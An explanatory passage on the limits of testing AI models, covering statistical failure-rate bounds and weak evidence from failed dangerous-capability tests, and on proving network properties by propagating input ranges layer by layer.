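A claim that a particular model is capable or safe needs evidence about that model, on the kind of inputs it will receive. Testing gives limited assurance. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen requests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar requests is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day at a million requests a day. This bound doesn't apply to different kinds of requests, such as those from a user who is deliberately looking for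 failures.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a further problem because testers want to know what the model could do under any prompt. If a model fails to help with a cyberattack when asked in ten ways, an eleventh might work, and fine-tuning would produce a different model. Failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability unless testers tried hard to make it succeed.

A proof about a particular network can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, if the neuron $\max(0,2x-1)$ receives inputs between 0 and 1, then $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output always lies between 0 and 1. Retraining can invalidate this proof, because if it changes the weight from 2 to 3, the output can reach 2.

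Passing such ranges through a network layer by layer gives a guarantee for the whole network, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$ is always 0, but if we bound its two terms separately for inputs between 0 and 1, we learn only that the result lies between −1 and 1. In a network with billions of weights, this loss of precision can build up over many layers until the guarantee rules out almost no outputs.
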